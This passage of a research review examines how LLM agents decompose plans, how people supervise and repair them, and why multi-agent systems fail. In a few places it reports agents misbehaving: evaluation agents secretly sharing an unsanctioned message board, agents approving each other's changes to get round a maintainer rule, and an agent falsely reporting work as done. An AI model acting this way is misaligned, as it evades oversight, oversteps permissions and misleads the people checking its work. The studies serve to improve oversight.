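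Trust ratings rose over the same period, from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but the question changed. Before the study, participants rated whether information from language models is accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting made appropriate changes. Someone could doubt a model's facts and still trust it to split a card, so part of the increase may be due to the different question.

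All 13 participants were volunteers from the researchers' own lab who used language models at least daily. People with less experience might benefit more from automatic editing, or might stop checking sooner.

### Revising part of a plan or the whole

Targeted feedback seems safer than revising the whole plan because it leaves the rest of the plan alone. To test this, He and colleagues took 200 correct plans and broke each in up to seven ways, for example by removing a step or assigning one to the wrong agent. The resulting benchmark has 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction that describes the repair.

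GPT-4o carried out the instructions under several conditions. In one, it received the whole plan and rewrote all of it. In another, it saw only the selected part and the variables passed into or out of it. In a third, it could read the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part. When it rewrote a part, the new version had to take the same inputs from the rest of the plan and supply the same outputs.

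For the arithmetic subset, He and colleagues also ran the repaired plans. They had chosen problems whose original plans gave the right answer, so a perfect repair should normally have restored that answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Repair needed | Whole plan revised | Part revised, only that part seen | Part revised, whole plan in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
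| Correct a description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Change the agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| All repairs | 84% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Local revision worked about as well as whole-plan revision when a description was wrong or two consecutive steps needed merging. Most of the gap between the two methods came from cases where a step was missing or parallel steps needed merging, which change how the parts of a plan connect. A user who wants to reword one card can reasonably have the model revise only that card, but local revision is riskier when a step is missing.

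The boundary check caught few of the bad repairs. When the model saw only the selected part of a plan, just 28 repairs across all 1,150 plans failed the check. For parallel merges, 99.5 percent of repairs passed, but only 2 percent of repairs on the arithmetic problems led to the right answer.

Relaxing the rule against new arrows across the boundary made the results worse. Accuracy fell from 54.5 to 18.7 percent when the model was given only the selected part, and from 65.7 to 50.6 percent when it had access to the whole plan. This suggests that the boundary was not too rigid, even though a missing step may need an input from elsewhere in the plan.

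He and colleagues also had the model read the whole plan and write a list of edits, which a program then applied one by one. A user can inspect such a list more easily than a rewritten plan. The reported accuracy was 55.3 percent, but this excludes 53 of the 250 plans, whose lists contained an invalid edit. If those count as failures, accuracy was about 44 percent. An early mistake could spoil later edits because they relied on the plan being in a particular state.

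The participant who feared that revising everything would ruin the plan may have overestimated the risk. For every kind of repair in the benchmark, whole-plan revision left an average of at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged. However, the instructions for whole-plan revision were precise and named the steps by number, while those for targeted feedback referred only to the selected part. The plans were also small enough for the model to read easily, and revising a plan with hundreds of steps could be much riskier.

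A smaller test used 51 plans with faults that GPT-3.5 Turbo had introduced by mistake, and GPT-5.4 stood in for the user. Whole-plan revision led to the right answer for 20 of the plans, and targeted revision for one. Targeted revision was at a disadvantage because GPT-5.4 had to choose the faulty part as well as describe the repair, though a real user would have to do the same. Many of the plans also had several connected faults. Newer planners make fewer such mistakes, and GPT-5-mini wrote only five faulty plans on the same 200 questions.

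Other researchers favour local repair. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) argues that failures are often local, and that replanning everything takes a lot of computation and can destroy parts that already work. Its method repairs the failed step together with the relevant earlier steps and the later steps that use its output. This is safer than repairing one card alone, because the repair can account for how later steps use the result. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes a narrower method, which revises only the current subtask and gives the model the results of the earlier subtasks that this subtask depends on, but not the full history.

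These positions are partly compatible. If an agent opened the wrong file, rerunning that subtask may be enough, since the plan was sound. If the plan lacks a step, the fault is in how the parts fit together, and a model that sees only one part may not recognise it. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) also limits what the model sees to one region of the plan, but asks it to find the step that introduced the first error. The step where a failure appears may only have received a bad input.

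### A repair that fits and still gives the wrong answer

One question in the AMBIPOM study asks how much profit Josh makes if he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that increase its value by 150 percent. If the increase is 150 percent of the purchase price, his profit is $70,000.

Suppose the second of the plan's four steps multiplies by 150 instead of 150 percent and stores the result in a variable called "increased_value". The user selects this step and writes, "Treat the rate as a percentage." The model receives the purchase price, the rate and the name of the output, but not the next step.

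The name could reasonably mean either the amount by which the house's value increased or its value after the increase. The rest of the plan relies on the first meaning, but the model uses the second.

| Step | Correct repair | Repair that only fits the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the price and the repairs | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| 2. Calculate "increased_value" | 80,000 × 1.5 = $120,000 | 80,000 × 2.5 = $200,000 |
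| 3. Add the price to "increased_value" | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 4. Subtract the total cost | $70,000 | $150,000 |

The repaired step passes the boundary check because it takes the same inputs as before and supplies one number under the same name. The percentage is also right, so someone who saw only step 2 would approve it. Step 3 looks correct on its own too, since it correctly adds its two inputs. But the plan as a whole counts the purchase price twice, which is a cross-subtask failure.

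A model that sees the whole plan could notice that step 3 adds the price again, but it might still miss this. In the benchmark, when the model rewrote just the selected part, seeing the whole plan raised accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. He and colleagues suggest that future tools preview each change and warn about disconnected steps and mismatched inputs and outputs. Such warnings would help with many of the faults in their benchmark, but not with the repeated price, because the input and output names all match.

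A clearer name, such as "amount_added_to_price", would probably prevent the mistake. A user could also add a condition that the final value must be 2.5 times the purchase price. A program would then reject $280,000 without having to identify the wrong step.

### Conditions that a program can check

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) makes such conditions part of the plan. It distinguishes goals, which describe the results the user wants, from tasks that may achieve them. For example, having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks. Unlike Playbook, OrchVis displays the goals and hides the tasks until the user asks for them.

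For a trip to San Francisco, the system works like this:

1. The user describes the trip, and a language model turns the description into a goal tree with branches for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary.
2. The system gives each goal conditions that a program can check, such as a maximum price. The user can edit the goals and their limits before any work begins.
3. The orchestrator assigns the subgoals to agents according to their tools and past performance.
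4. A verifier compares the results with the conditions and flags any goal that is incomplete or conflicts with another.
5. If there is a conflict, the screen shows the goals and agents involved and suggests repairs. The orchestrator pauses only the affected branches.

Some conditions are hard, meaning the result must meet them, and others are soft preferences. The verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and also calculates a score:

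*S* = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + *λ* × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions).

The weight *λ* determines how much preferences count. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a trip has five hard conditions. A trip that breaks one condition but satisfies every preference scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while one that meets all five but satisfies no preferences scores 1.0. Someone comparing trips by score would choose the one that breaks a hard condition. With five hard conditions, *λ* has to be below 0.2 to rule this out, so users should look at the yes-or-no result before the score.

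Zhou leaves user testing of OrchVis to future work and doesn't measure how often the system finds real conflicts or raises false alarms. In a separate study, *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), 48 people monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Confirming the agents' steps at chosen points along the way instead of only at the end reduced completion time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. This supports checking during the work, but it isn't evidence that OrchVis's goal tree or conflict warnings help.

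### What a conflict check can catch

Zhou gives the example of a flight that conflicts with an evening show. Suppose the flight lands at 7:15 pm, the show begins at 8 pm, and the theatre is an hour from the airport. The flight is within budget and the show is on the right evening, so both goals pass their own checks. A program can still find the conflict if it also checks that the landing time plus the travel time is no later than the start of the show.

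Some conditions are general enough to catch conflicts nobody anticipated. A rule that the traveller can't be in two places at once applies to every pair of events, including pairs the user never compared. A condition on the root goal can similarly catch a bad split, such as the spending caps in the workshop example.

Conditions also help catch plans that sound right but stop too early. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to move all the dishes from a table to the sink. If there are two dishes, a plan that moves only one may look likely to succeed but still not do what the person asked. The system therefore uses a language model to turn the instruction into a condition, then checks each candidate plan against it.

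No such check can catch a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down. If neither a wheelchair user nor the model lists step-free access as a condition, a trip to a theatre with stairs and no lift can meet every listed condition. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a robot receives only some of a person's goals and a language model has to guess the rest. OrchVis lets users add missing conditions before work begins, but they have to think of them. They may not see which conditions are already there, because OrchVis initially collapses the lower levels of the tree.

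The classical planners that looked for threats to causal links had a list of every action's effects. Agents that book trips or write software rarely have such a list, so someone has to foresee which side effects matter.

A written condition can also be wrong. Suppose the user wants a return ticket for under $400, but the model writes the condition as under $400 each way. The agent may then buy a $700 ticket, and the verifier will approve it because both work from the same mistaken condition. The user could catch the mistake by reading the condition before the work starts, but not by seeing only that the flight goal has passed.

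A correct condition can still give a wrong result if the evidence is wrong. When an agent returns text or an image, OrchVis has a language model extract the facts before a program compares them with the conditions. If the model mistakes a departure time for an arrival time, the program will check the wrong time. *Agents as Software* (2026) calls conditions evaluated by language models "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". For important bookings, the agent could return times and prices directly from the airline's records in fixed fields, which would leave less for a model to misread.

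A later change can also undo a goal that was already met, as in the Sussman anomaly. *LiveAsset* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's output against requirements learned from a user's past corrections. After every output, the system rechecks all the requirements it has selected, including those the agent had already met.

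## Whether displayed plans help people find errors

The studies of AIPOM and AMBIPOM were small. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 248 people recruited online. They used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan with up to three levels of steps, then carried it out in a simulated environment, so no real money was involved.

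### Editing plans and supervising actions

The experiment varied how much control people had over the plan and over the work itself. Before the work began, some participants could add, delete, reword or split steps in the plan, while others had to accept it as it was. During the work, some could approve, correct or replace each action, while others only received the result. These combinations made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

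He, Demartini and Gadiraju graded every plan from 1 to 5, checked whether the final result was correct, and asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the assistant's six original plans were faulty. The table shows how many people in the group with no control trusted each plan, and how often the result was correct.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct with no control | Correct with control over both stages |
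|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Faulty | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Faulty | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan had one step for logging in and another called "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with both trades beneath it. The assistant could turn each top-level step into only one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars, even though the plan looked like a sensible goal tree. Fixing this meant splitting the second step in two. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. People who controlled only the actions never did,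 because they couldn't add a missing one.

The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the actions got a correct result 22 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for people who didn't.

Editing also made good plans worse. Alarms were set correctly 95 percent of the time when people had no control, but 75 percent of the time when they could edit the plan but not the actions. The average grades of the three good plans dropped from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Across all six tasks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People who could control both the plan and the actions got 56 percent of results right, and people with no control got 54 percent, which is not a significant difference. Editing plans also made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding.

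### Trust that hardly depended on the plan

Control didn't make people better at telling good plans from faulty ones. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted any other plan. Trusting all six original plans would therefore score 50 percent, and all four groups averaged 50 or 51 percent. The correlation between a plan's grade and people's trust in it was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

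The paper also reports a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's grade and calibrated trust. This mostly follows from the scoring, since anyone who trusts every plan will be right about the good plans and wrong about the faulty ones. The correlation therefore does not show that people judged good plans more carefully.

The grades are an imperfect standard. The faulty credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was fairly reasonable, and the good plan for Japan usually failed. But people's trust didn't match the plans' success rates either. Between 79 and 94 percent of people with no control trusted each plan, while the success rates ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

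Even a careful reader could not have predicted many of these failures from the plan. Plans with the top grade still led to a wrong result about a third of the time, nearly always because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)" and wanted to test a plan, see the result and then go back to planning, which the experiment didn't allow.

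People can also misjudge plans they carry out themselves. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people maths and trivia questions and, for each question, two plans written by language models. Participants chose the plan they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random. Their preferences predicted which plan led to faster and more accurate answers less than 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People tended to prefer short plans and plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted how much a plan helped.

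### Checking finished work in Magentic-UI

A supervisor who has approved a plan still has to check the finished work. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft Research prototype for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. The screen shows the plan, every action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check this agent's work, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

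In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find how much a family with two young children would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

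If the agent's estimate was $5 too low, the family's savings would look $20 smaller than they were, because one child would pay that price on four visits. The plan to look up the prices, multiply and subtract would still be sound.

The score of ten wrong attempts reflects the combined performance of the person and the agent, so it overstates how badly people checked. Still, every participant had the full trace, which recorded the agent's steps and stated reasons. Nine of the 12 complained that the explanations, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

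The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished:

- **Flowchart.** A diagram shows the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A short text justifies the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification.** A checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, and a second list gives the assumptions the agent made, such as that the family isn't bringing guests.

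Participants could still open the full trace. The numbers of answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

People did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which focuses most on the process, and best with the specification, which focuses most on the result. However, each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had errors that were harder to find. The scoring also varied between displays. Replying that there was insufficient information counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each other display. People also spent longest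 on wrong answers with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them find more errors.

The third study used a fairer comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays.

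| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

### What Hedges' *g* measures

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual results vary. For the times and confidence ratings in the table, it is

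*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ is the average with the new display, *M*₂ is the average with the ordinary trace and *s* is the standard deviation, pooled across the two. The factor *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ results, it is approximately

*J* = 1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9).

People who found an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives a standardized difference of about −0.67. With 13 results for each display, the small-sample correction *J* is about 0.97, which makes Hedges' *g* −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

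The interval gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time, it extends from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, it extends from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the display has no effect. Researchers would need about 480 independent judgements for each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. This study had 48, from only 12 people.

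The interval for the confidence result barely excludes zero. Like the interval for time, it depends on all the judgements being independent, but one person could contribute several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each display, so the new display's requirements and assumptions didn't help them find more errors in this sample. Participants made two more correct judgements with the new display because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new one. Those who missed an error were more confident when using the new display.

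Many participants checked answers by redoing the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. Habit could also lead people to check less. AMBIPOM's participants checked less as their sessions went on, and *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that developers who repeatedly review agents' code approve more of it and comment less on individual lines.

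In a larger study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. They too were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. The study didn't compare ways of displaying a plan, so it can't show whether plans add to this confidence.

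### Taking a reasonable process as evidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that people missed some errors because they treated a reasonable-looking process as evidence that the answer was right. In the second study, six of the 12 participants gave this reason for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

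A reasonable-looking process is strong evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers rarely come with one. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and a reasonable-looking process accompanies 95 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. Seeing such a process should raise a supervisor's confidence in the answer from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. Language models write sensible plans easily, so a supervisor who treats a sensible plan as strong evidence will accept many wrong answers.

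This would explain why a flowchart could do more harm than good. It shows that the agent looked up the ticket prices, as a careful person would, but it may not show that one of the prices was an estimate. Supervisors may make a similar mistake before the work begins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Oota and colleagues' tests contradict that assumption.

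The checklist in the third study may also have misled people because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to people's confidence.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had a larger sample of 233 people check ten factual claims with help from an AI system that was right about seven of them. The system divided each claim into three smaller statements and judged them one by one. The researchers had selected claims that the system divided correctly, so its errors came from judging the statements.

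Participants first judged each claim themselves, then saw the system's advice and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw the three statements and the system's verdict on each. A third saw the same as the second but had to check the statements themselves first, and a fourth also had to rate how useful each source document was. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged from the published results for each claim.

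| | Advice only | Advice and steps | Checked the steps first | Also rated the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three claims with wrong advice | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Seven claims with right advice | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |

Showing people the steps made them worse at rejecting wrong advice and no better at accepting right advice. People who were right at first and then received wrong advice kept the right answer an average of 73 percent of the time with advice alone and 47 percent when they also saw the steps. Checking the steps first raised this to 65 percent, but people who did so also rejected more good advice. Adding the document ratings gave the worst overall accuracy and the highest mental workload.

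This experiment supports the idea that a visible breakdown can increase overreliance even when the breakdown is correct. It also suggests that people should form their own view of each subtask before seeing the agent's result. But only three claims came with wrong advice, and the results varied between them. For one of these claims, 15 percent of people who checked the steps first ended up with the right answer, compared with 33 percent of those who saw only the advice.

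### Why people still want to see the process

People also use the process to find errors, so hiding it isn't a good solution. In the second Magentic-UI study, one task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent's process had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. A supervisor can see this kind of fault in the decomposition from a flowchart, without examining any details. A checklist could include the same requirement, but it could also leave out the question that matters, as GPT-5-mini's subtasks did in the deception tests.

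Participants also felt lost with the specification, which showed only requirements and assumptions. One said its "context is very torn apart", and another didn't know how to fit its separate items into a decision. They opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. On average, participants ranked the full trace as their least favorite display, but those who were asked about checking ranked it as the most useful for that. Many wanted a short overview from which they could open the details. A goal tree could provide this if each goal linked to the evidence that the agent had met it.

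A shared plan can also help people direct an agent. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an agent work through a plan together. The agent proposes steps, such as finding papers and summarising them. The researcher can edit the steps, do some themselves, run them one at a time and correct a result before the agent uses it. They can also return to the plan after seeing a result, which participants in the plan-then-execute experiment could not do.

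Sixteen researchers worked on open questions from their own projects using both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated how easily they could steer each system towards something helpful. The median was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. The two systems didn't differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful people found the results. Participants edited about a third of the plan steps. One said that chat had no easy way to fix a mistake, whereas in Cocoa they could go back to a particular step and change it.

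In a later trial, seven of the researchers used Cocoa for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially those involving strategic decisions or close reading. One researcher kept the step about the project's main innovation because nobody had done it before and they didn't trust the agent with it. This is a sensible way to use a plan for oversight, since the researcher can decide in advance which subtasks need human judgement.

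The comparison with chat doesn't show which feature helped, because Cocoa added an editable plan, direct editing of results and step-by-step execution at once. Feng and colleagues also didn't measure whether people found more errors. Participants spent 34 percent of their time inspecting results in Cocoa and 54 percent in chat. They may have needed less time because the results were better organised, or they may have checked less thoroughly. To find out, researchers could plant irrelevant papers or false summaries in the agent's results and count how many people correct them.

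Shared planning could also prevent errors without making people better at noticing them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. In that comparison, the oversight method had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

Cocoa's users also had the advantage of working on their own research, so they could often recognise an irrelevant paper from its title. The aquarium visitors lacked this advantage. Someone who doesn't know the price of a youth ticket can't tell from a plan, however clear, that the agent guessed it.

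## Failures that arise between agents

The people checking the aquarium trip missed an error inside a single step, the estimated ticket price. Failures that arise between subtasks are harder to find because every step passes its own check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole. These failures have several causes, and a goal tree reveals some much better than others.

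### Five causes and what a tree would show

Sometimes a requirement of the whole task is missing from every subtask. Suppose a shop wants a web page that loads within two seconds, and an orchestrator asks three agents for a photo gallery, a review section and a payment form. If the orchestrator doesn't mention speed to any of them, all three parts can work while the page takes five seconds to load. A goal tree can expose this before work starts, because a supervisor can see that speed appears at the root and nowhere below it. But if the orchestrator also left speed out of the root goal, the tree will look complete.

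Agents can also make incompatible assumptions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming tests for pairs of agents, includes a case in which two agents extend a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent adds an option that determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. The other adds an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchange ten messages, over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each will edit. The first agent's version correctly treats the two spellings as the same by default. The second agent adds the first agent's option to its version but reports the opposite default, and neither agent notices. A goal tree would show two sensible leaves, and it would show the default only if someone had written it into one of them.

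Another pair failed because both agents changed the same file. One added two functions, and the other rewrote a class in the same part. The merging software reported no conflict, but the result lacked the two functions. In a goal tree, these tasks would be on separate branches. A plan graph might have no arrow between them either, since neither agent needed the other's output. As in the Sussman anomaly, the supervisor would have to know that both branches affect the same thing, for example from a list of the files each agent may change.

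An orchestrator can leave out context when it hands over a task. If a user wants a medical leaflet translated for children, but the translating agent receives only "translate this leaflet into Spanish", it may write an accurate translation that children can't follow. The supervisor's tree could still look correct, because it could show "make the leaflet suitable for children" directly above the translation. The supervisor would need to read the exact text the agent received to find the fault. Ding, Zhai and colleagues also found in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026) that a model judged harm less reliably when it received subtasks instead of the full instruction.

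Longer chains of delegation make such losses more likely. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that agents may pass on a slightly wrong request without questioning it. If each handover has an independent 5 percent chance of dropping a particular requirement, the chance of losing it over five handovers is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Finally, agents may communicate outside the structure their designers assigned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. About 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated evaluation agents had shared an unsanctioned message board. A tree of their assigned tasks would have shown separate branches even though the agents were no longer working separately.

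Agents can also bypass the assigned structure by doing each other favours. In one experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an agent needs a change to a file that belongs to another team. The rules require approval from a maintainer, who is unavailable. The other team's agent can make the change itself or approve it as a favour, and the agents start doing such favours as they work through a series of tasks. A goal tree would show who owns each task, but a supervisor would need a log of messages and file changes to see who did what.

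### Failures of design, coordination and checking

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied recorded runs and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three categories, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They counted a run as a failure if the agents didn't achieve the intended objective. Their full collection has 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent software frameworks.

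| Category | Share of failures | Example | Where a supervisor could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent disobeys its task description or repeats a finished step | Task and role descriptions |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent ignores another's input or doesn't ask for missing information | Handovers |
| Task verification | About 24% | No agent properly checks the output | Criteria for accepting the result |

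To test whether people could apply the categories consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. If *pₒ* is the share of cases on which people agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

If chance would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means people agreed 94 percent of the time. That agreement is high, but it was measured on a small sample. A language model labelled the full collection, so the shares also depend on how well the model applied the categories.

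Many of these failures aren't cross-subtask failures. For example, an agent that disobeys its task description should fail its own local check. A cross-subtask failure can involve all three categories. In the web page example, the orchestrator left out the speed requirement (design), no agent asked about it (coordination) and nobody timed the finished page (checking). Fixing any one of these might have prevented the failure, so the most common category isn't necessarily the best place to intervene.

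When checking fails, an earlier mistake usually gets through. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast that several agents made in sequence. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. A goal tree could still show both "gather evidence" and "estimate the probability" as complete.

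The kinds of failure also depend on how a system is built. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, apply only when agents share one process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that these failures don't arise among agents that keep private records. The paper adds others, including "delegation without integration", whose closest MAST equivalent is ignoring another agent's input. A supervisor who sees only that an agent delegated a task and received an answer can't tell whether the agent used the answer.

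### One agent or two for the same job

CooperBench measures how much worse coding agents perform when they divide interdependent work. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two small features that can work together but often require changes to the same or connected code. Khatua and colleagues wrote a combined solution for every group of features to make sure the features were compatible.

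Each agent sees only its own feature and works in a separate copy of the code, but can send messages to the other. A program then merges their work and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features. The success rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
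| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give an average drop of 30 percent in their summary, but total successes across the five models fell from 1,039 to 558, a drop of 46 percent. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better at both versions of the task.

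Dividing the work probably does not by itself explain most of the two-agent failures. Two GPT-5 agents failed 469 tasks, but a single GPT-5 agent failed 337. If the single agent could do every task that the pair could, dividing the work accounts for 132 of the pair's failures, or 28 percent.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The single agent knows both requirements and can run all its code together, while each member of a pair knows only one requirement and can't see the other's code. Two later experiments try to separate these effects. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares a single agent with two agents that take turns in one workspace and with two that work at the same time. In some conditions, the simultaneous agents also receive the tests for their own features, which helps distinguish incorrect features from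 correct ones that don't work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests the effect of outdated information by letting some agents see other agents' completed changes.

Khatua and colleagues also increased the number of agents on a smaller set of 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If features succeed independently, a success rate of 68.6 percent for two implies √0.686, or 83 percent, for each. The rate would then be 57 percent for three features and 47 percent for four, both higher than the actual results.

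Another calculation treats every pair of agents as a possible source of failure. Three agents form three pairs, and four form six. If each pair independently had a 68.6 percent chance of working together, the success rate would be 32 percent for three agents and 10 percent for four. The actual rates fall between those predicted by the two calculations, which suggests that adding agents caused problems beyond the extra work, but that not every pair was a separate risk.

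### What the agents told each other

Agents in CooperBench that could message each other spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so, but they were no more successful than agents that couldn't. Messages helped them avoid editing the same lines. With GPT-5, the simplest merging method succeeded in 20.4 percent of tasks when agents could communicate and 13.9 percent when they couldn't. After better merging methods had dealt with the remaining conflicts, the rate was 27.9 percent in both conditions.

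Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents were fairly good at dividing up the lines of a file but often failed to agree on what their code should do, such as the default for grouping cities. The researchers' prompt may have contributed to this, because they told agents to prevent merge conflicts and give exact file paths and line numbers but gave no similarly specific instruction to agree on default values or other behaviour.

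The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other acted as if that work weren't happening. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent the agents didn't share necessary information. Sending more messages would mainly help with the last group.

In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add two settings to a piece of code and later reported, with a tick, that it had, but the merged code contained only one. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant line of code into their messages, so that the other agent has something concrete to check.

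Early planning may also help. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent for the others. However, the researchers didn't assign agents to plan early or late, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

### Passing requirements down to every subtask

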